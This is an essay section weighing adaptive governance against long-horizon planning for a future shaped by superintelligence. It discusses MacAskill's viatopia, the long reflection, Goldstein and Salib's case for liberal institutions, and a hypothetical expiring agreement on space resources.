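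## Whether adaptation needs a destination

Protecting the power to correct mistakes does not settle what counts as a mistake. Officials in the American duck programme could not choose a hunting season until they had agreed on an objective, and London's flood planners can tell that a wall is failing only because a standard specifies how rare a flood should be. No such standard exists for a whole society over several centuries. A common objection to adaptive governance is that, without one, a society that monitors and revises its rules merely drifts in whatever direction the strongest groups of the day choose.

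One reply is that people can often recognise an error without sharing an aim. Nobody in Canada wanted the cod to disappear, whatever they thought the fishery was for. Popper's piecemeal reform relies on agreement of this kind, but it helps little when fixing one evil means leaving another in place.

### Aiming for a waystation

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, raises this problem in *Viatopia* (2026). During a transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in every field, governments would face many huge problems at once. They might speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain time for security and cooperation. Both courses would deal with a real evil, so governments could not choose between them just by aiming to deal with evils. MacAskill also rejects utopian planning, because later generations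 have found most past utopias repellent and would probably think the same of ours.

He proposes aiming for viatopia, a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. People lost in the wilderness do something similar when they climb to higher ground before choosing a direction.

MacAskill describes such a state by borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that rational people want certain "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, whatever else they want. The equivalents for a society might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that would help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win. He also wants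 these arrangements to be hard to overturn.

Viatopia therefore leaves the outcome open but fixes much else. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, MacAskill compares it to the convention that wrote the American constitution, which locked in a way of making decisions and left most of the decisions for later. But people who set up a process can easily write their own interests into it. The convention's delegates barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and made that clause unamendable until then.

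The long reflection, an earlier proposal by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, is one version of viatopia. Humanity would first make itself safe from calamity, then debate what a good society is, for many centuries if necessary, before doing anything irreversible such as settling other stars. This applies the option value argument on the largest possible scale. Ord has estimated that the part of the universe people could ever reach shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year, so even a thousand years of delay would lose very little of it. People living through the delay could lose much more if it held back technology that would have helped them.

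The long reflection fixes what people may not do in the meantime. Somebody would also have to decide when they had reflected enough.

### Choosing institutions instead of outcomes

Goldstein and Salib prefer to ask which institutions are most likely to lead to good outcomes, rather than what those outcomes are. Their answer is markets, governed by democracies that correct market failures. They compare writers who fear for the far future with Karl Marx. Marx correctly saw that industry was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, and he predicted a crisis. Industrial democracies instead built welfare states, and nobody in Marx's time could have predicted the details.

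To test whether liberal institutions would work as well in future, they take the standard arguments for markets and democracy and ask whether each would survive advanced AI, very fast growth and the settlement of space:

| Argument | How it works | Their verdict for the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Prices bring out knowledge that people cannot put into words | Holds, because some of this knowledge exists only once people face a choice |
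| Innovation | Firms that invent things take business from those that don't | Holds unless new ideas run out |
| Pooled judgement | Many voters together judge better than one | Weakens as technology makes individual forecasts more accurate |
| Public goods | A leader who needs millions of supporters can please them more cheaply with roads and schools than with gifts | Holds |
| Credible promises | The rich can promise lasting redistribution, because the poor can vote for it | Depends on whether people can still threaten to revolt |
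| Error correction | Voters remove bad rulers without bloodshed | Strengthens, because policy will be more uncertain and dictators may live much longer |
| Compromise | Elections and rights let people with different values live together | Strengthens, because humans and AIs may disagree more, with more at stake |

Advocates of adaptive governance can answer the charge of drift by pointing to error correction. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. An error is therefore whatever makes enough voters unhappy, and that standard changes as voters change. The losing side accepts a result because it expects to win another time. Democracies can also use the same methods to revise their voting systems and constitutions.

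Even this approach fixes some things in advance. AI systems are cheap to copy, and if each copy had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that only do what their owners want, and limiting the total share of votes held by AIs with their own goals. They expect that many such rules would have to go into constitutions, where ordinary majorities couldn't change them.

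Liberals can also have a long-range aim. Schmidt argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that people who care about the far future should be liberals, particularly when they are unsure about facts and morality. But Schmidt also thinks securing the freedom of future people can justify some limits on freedom now, for example to slow climate change.

### The temptation to take a shortcut

Goldstein and Salib call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because both sound liberal in the abstract but might require illiberal means. MacAskill formally defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the best feasible outcome and an 80% chance of producing nothing of value. Ordinary liberal institutions would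 certainly produce a society worth 45%. The seizure is worth only 10% on average (0.2 × 50%), but only the seizure could reach the threshold. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which option a believer in viatopia should choose.

Fin Moorhouse, who works with MacAskill, answered a similar question in a forum discussion, *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*. He said nobody thinks people should always do whatever makes a great future most likely. In his view, asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is a rule of thumb for finding the action with the highest expected value, and he expects concentrated power to look bad by either test. His answer solves the arithmetic problem, since the seizure has by far the lower expected value. But a group that trusts its own morals will probably put its chance of success well above 20%, so the political danger remains.

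Goldstein and Salib object to the long reflection because of economic growth. At 3% a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in two centuries, and that much growth changes nearly everything. A society that wanted to finish reflecting before anything drastic happened would have to stop growing, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. If the reflection means only the arguing that free societies already do, they cannot see what the proposal adds. AI might do centuries of reflection in an hour, but society would then have to either force people to obey its conclusions or leave them free not to.

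The objection is strong against halting change in general but weaker against postponing a few specific acts, since a society could grow for a long time on Earth without claiming other stars. But postponing so few acts would prevent only a small share of the irreversible mistakes people might make.

### Errors that leave everyone content

Voters can correct only the errors that trouble them. Ordinary institutions might therefore settle into a future that gives nobody a reason to complain but falls far short of what was possible. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a hundred billion happy people who can live almost as they like, with no war, very little animal suffering and a restored natural world. They argue that even this society could have lost most of the value within its reach.

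One way is by mistreating digital minds. If some computer programs can have good or bad lives, they may come to vastly outnumber people. Owners who treated them as ordinary software might make most lives much worse than necessary without making any human voter unhappy. Factory farming is a present-day example, in which tens of billions of animals a year live in misery and cannot vote. People might also learn to engineer their own preferences, or their children's, so that they felt satisfied with a poor situation.

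Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to show how one flaw could do so much damage. Let the value of a future be the product of *N* factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1:

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

With five factors, a society that scores 0.9 on all of them has a value of 0.59. If it scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth, its value is below 0.07, although its average score is 0.74. If every score is random, with all scores equally likely, the expected value is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. The best future in a thousand reaches only about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures are at least half as good as that one.

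The model assumes much of its conclusion. Societies do not score at random, and one that treats its citizens well may be more likely to notice how it treats other minds. The factors may also add up instead of multiplying, so success in one could make up for failure in another. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views are still demanding. For example, if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, filling our galaxy with flourishing lives would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible. Many readers will take that as a reason to doubt the moral view. Moorhouse warns against seeing such futures as bleak, since they could be far better than the present.

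A narrow target can be easy to hit when people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. But engineers could also see when an aircraft crashed, while a society that is wrong about digital minds may get no comparable sign of its error.

Goldstein and Salib reply that liberalism would still be the best choice if it achieved only 10% of what was possible, provided no other system achieved more. They also expect free debate to improve people's values over time, because anyone who avoids unwelcome arguments has to avoid the people who make them, and so wins few converts. They acknowledge that this works only if true ideas spread better than merely catchy ones. Some history supports them. British voters campaigned against the slave trade, and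 Parliament banned it in 1807 even though none of its victims could vote.

Their case depends on treating welfare as people getting what they want. They accept that if welfare instead consists of things such as pleasure, friendship or knowledge, markets could satisfy everyone's preferences and still miss what matters. Somebody would then have to keep asking whether a contented society is a good one, which liberal institutions allow but do not ensure.

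### Who does the adjusting

People may also fail to complain because others have power over them. Cleaver and Whaley (2018), in *Understanding process, power, and meaning in adaptive governance*, draw on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who identified three forms of power. A group can win a public decision, keep a subject off the agenda, or shape what others want so that they never think to object. The last two can prevent correction even when meetings are open and votes are fair.

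The Coastal Ring, an association of three villages in northern Sweden, shows the difference this makes. It formed after the mouth of the local river became part of a European conservation network, which many villagers resented as interference. By about 2004 the county authority was paying the association to manage a nature reserve on a nearby island. Cleaver and Whaley think the villagers and officials never resolved their differences. Each side used the money, laws, knowledge and contacts it had to reach a position it could live with. Writers on adaptive governance would usually describe the same events in terms of trust, learning and a shared vision.

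The villagers did well from this arrangement, but people with fewer resources may not. Cleaver and Whaley cite research on flooding in Accra, Ghana, where people's adaptations drew on local custom and reinforced the chiefs' power. When a flood plan moves homes away from a river, the agency can report that it has adapted, but the residents have to move. Cleaver and Whaley reinterpret published cases, so they cannot say how often adaptive schemes hide such burdens. They also use their own standard of error, judging institutions by social justice rather than durability.

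The economist Robin Hanson doubts that societies could steer themselves toward a goal even if they agreed on one. In *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he describes two ways cultures could stay adaptive, meaning able to survive in the long run. Blind evolution needs many different cultures, strong selection between them, and conditions that do not change too fast, and he thinks the modern world falls far short of these requirements. Managed evolution needs a society to pursue a suitable goal deliberately, and he says no form of government has proved competent at that.

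Hanson suspects that people would not make sacrifices for something as abstract as adaptation, and that adaptation would be hard to measure. He suggests a goal that goes along with adaptation and that people could treat as sacred, such as having a million people live in space. In a poll he ran, about half the respondents chose this kind of goal as the most promising of four options. The poll is weak evidence that such a goal would work, and a culture can survive for a very long time while treating people badly. But Hanson starts with adaptation as the purpose and still ends up looking for a destination, which suggests that adaptation may need one.

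In an essay for Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, the designer Indy Johar also argues that civilisation should aim to preserve its options. Johar says that closing off futures nobody can list carries an effectively infinite risk. Since every decision closes off some futures, that argument would count equally against all decisions. Johar then calls for "deep attractors", coherent pictures of the future that would help people coordinate.

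### A space agreement that expires

Space resources are a hard test for all these views. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the Sun's output could outgrow every rival without fighting. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or other celestial bodies, but governments disagree about whether this covers the resources they extract.

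In McGill University's *After Artemis II*, the legal scholar Jack Wright Nelson describes the current positions. The Artemis Accords, an American-led political understanding with 67 signatories by May 2026, state that extraction is not inherently appropriation. China opposes letting any country permanently occupy a site to keep others out, and Russia has suggested an international body like the one that governs deep-seabed mining. A United Nations group is due to produce non-binding principles by 2027. *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) adds that fewer countries now accept the idea of space as a commons, which makes it less useful as a basis for agreement.

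Suppose the main powers nonetheless agreed that for twenty years nobody would take more than small, scientific quantities of material from space, and that the agreement would lapse unless all of them renewed it. MacAskill recommends something similar in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He would delay large claims in space and give major new laws and institutions an expiry date, much as Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should lapse after 19 years. None of the other writers has judged this exact agreement, but their arguments point to different advice:

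| View | During the twenty years | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Viatopia | Support the agreement, and use the time to spread power and work out rules | Adopt lasting rules if people know enough, and otherwise renew |
| Long reflection | Support it, because nobody could easily reverse the settlement of other stars | Renew until the moral questions are clearer |
| Long-term liberalism | Prefer property rights to a ban | Let it lapse, and let owners trade |
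| Critique of power | Ask who wrote the terms and who loses by waiting | Ask who gains if renewal fails |
| Hanson's sacred goal | Oppose the agreement if it stops people from living in space | Let it lapse |

Goldstein and Salib argue that the first owners of a resource seldom keep control of it, because trade moves it to whoever can use it best. Common ownership gives nobody much reason to invest, and if everyone on Earth owned an equal share, a user would have to bargain with billions of people. They therefore favour property in medium-sized pieces, even if the first to arrive can claim it, and have also suggested auctions. A democracy could break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911, but Standard Oil was subject to American courts, and no court has that kind of authority over the United States or China.

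Expiry by default also favours whichever country can launch the most. In Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss the possibility that SpaceX's Starship rocket will give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. A country in that position could refuse to renew the agreement and bring about a free-for-all that it was bound to win. MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite network, whose founders began with interim agreements and took nine years to replace them. He says the temporary terms helped to persuade other countries to join. Those countries could expect to catch up with American technology and bargain for better terms later. The leader in launch capacity, however, may have widened its lead by the time a space agreement expires.

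Repeated renewal would also be a poor foundation for a long reflection. A twenty-year agreement would need 14 renewals in a row to last three centuries. If each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the agreement would have only a 23% chance of lasting that long.

Negotiators could instead make the agreement continue by default. The ban on mining in Antarctica, in force since 1998, has no expiry date. From 2048, any country with a vote can call for a review, but the countries cannot lift the ban without binding rules on mining to replace it. Continuing by default protects against a scramble, but it could let a few countries block reasonable use of space for centuries.

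A better design would specify the rules that apply if renewal fails, such as auctions with a cap on each country's holdings. The leading country would gain less by stalling, and nobody could keep space closed forever. But that country might refuse to sign, and Moorhouse does not expect binding space treaties to hold anyway. The negotiators would also have to agree now on roughly what a fair division looks like, a question they hoped to postpone.

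### How much of the contrast survives

Adaptive governance differs most clearly from long-horizon planning when planners choose a particular future and a route to it. The two differ much less on basic rules about who holds power, because MacAskill, Goldstein and Salib all want to bind later generations to some of those rules. But they would fix different things from the planners. Unlike a detailed plan for the good society, a rule that lets people remove their rulers remains useful even if the people who wrote it were wrong about nearly everything else.

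Adaptation needs a checkable standard of error more than it needs a destination. Nobody can measure whether a society has half the expected value of the best feasible future, so no institution could use that to decide when to change course. But outsiders can check whether rulers leave office when they lose an election, how much of the world's computing or launch capacity one country controls, and how beings who cannot vote are faring. Each of these indicators reflects a view of what matters, and people should expect to revise the list.

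Moorhouse hopes that aiming for a great future and making steady improvements will usually involve the same actions. The philosopher Gerald Gaus warned in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that they sometimes won't, because the nearest improvement may lead away from the best society. Then the nearest improvement is usually the better choice, since people can see it more clearly and learn from it. The exception is a step they could not reverse, such as giving the solar system to whoever reaches it first.
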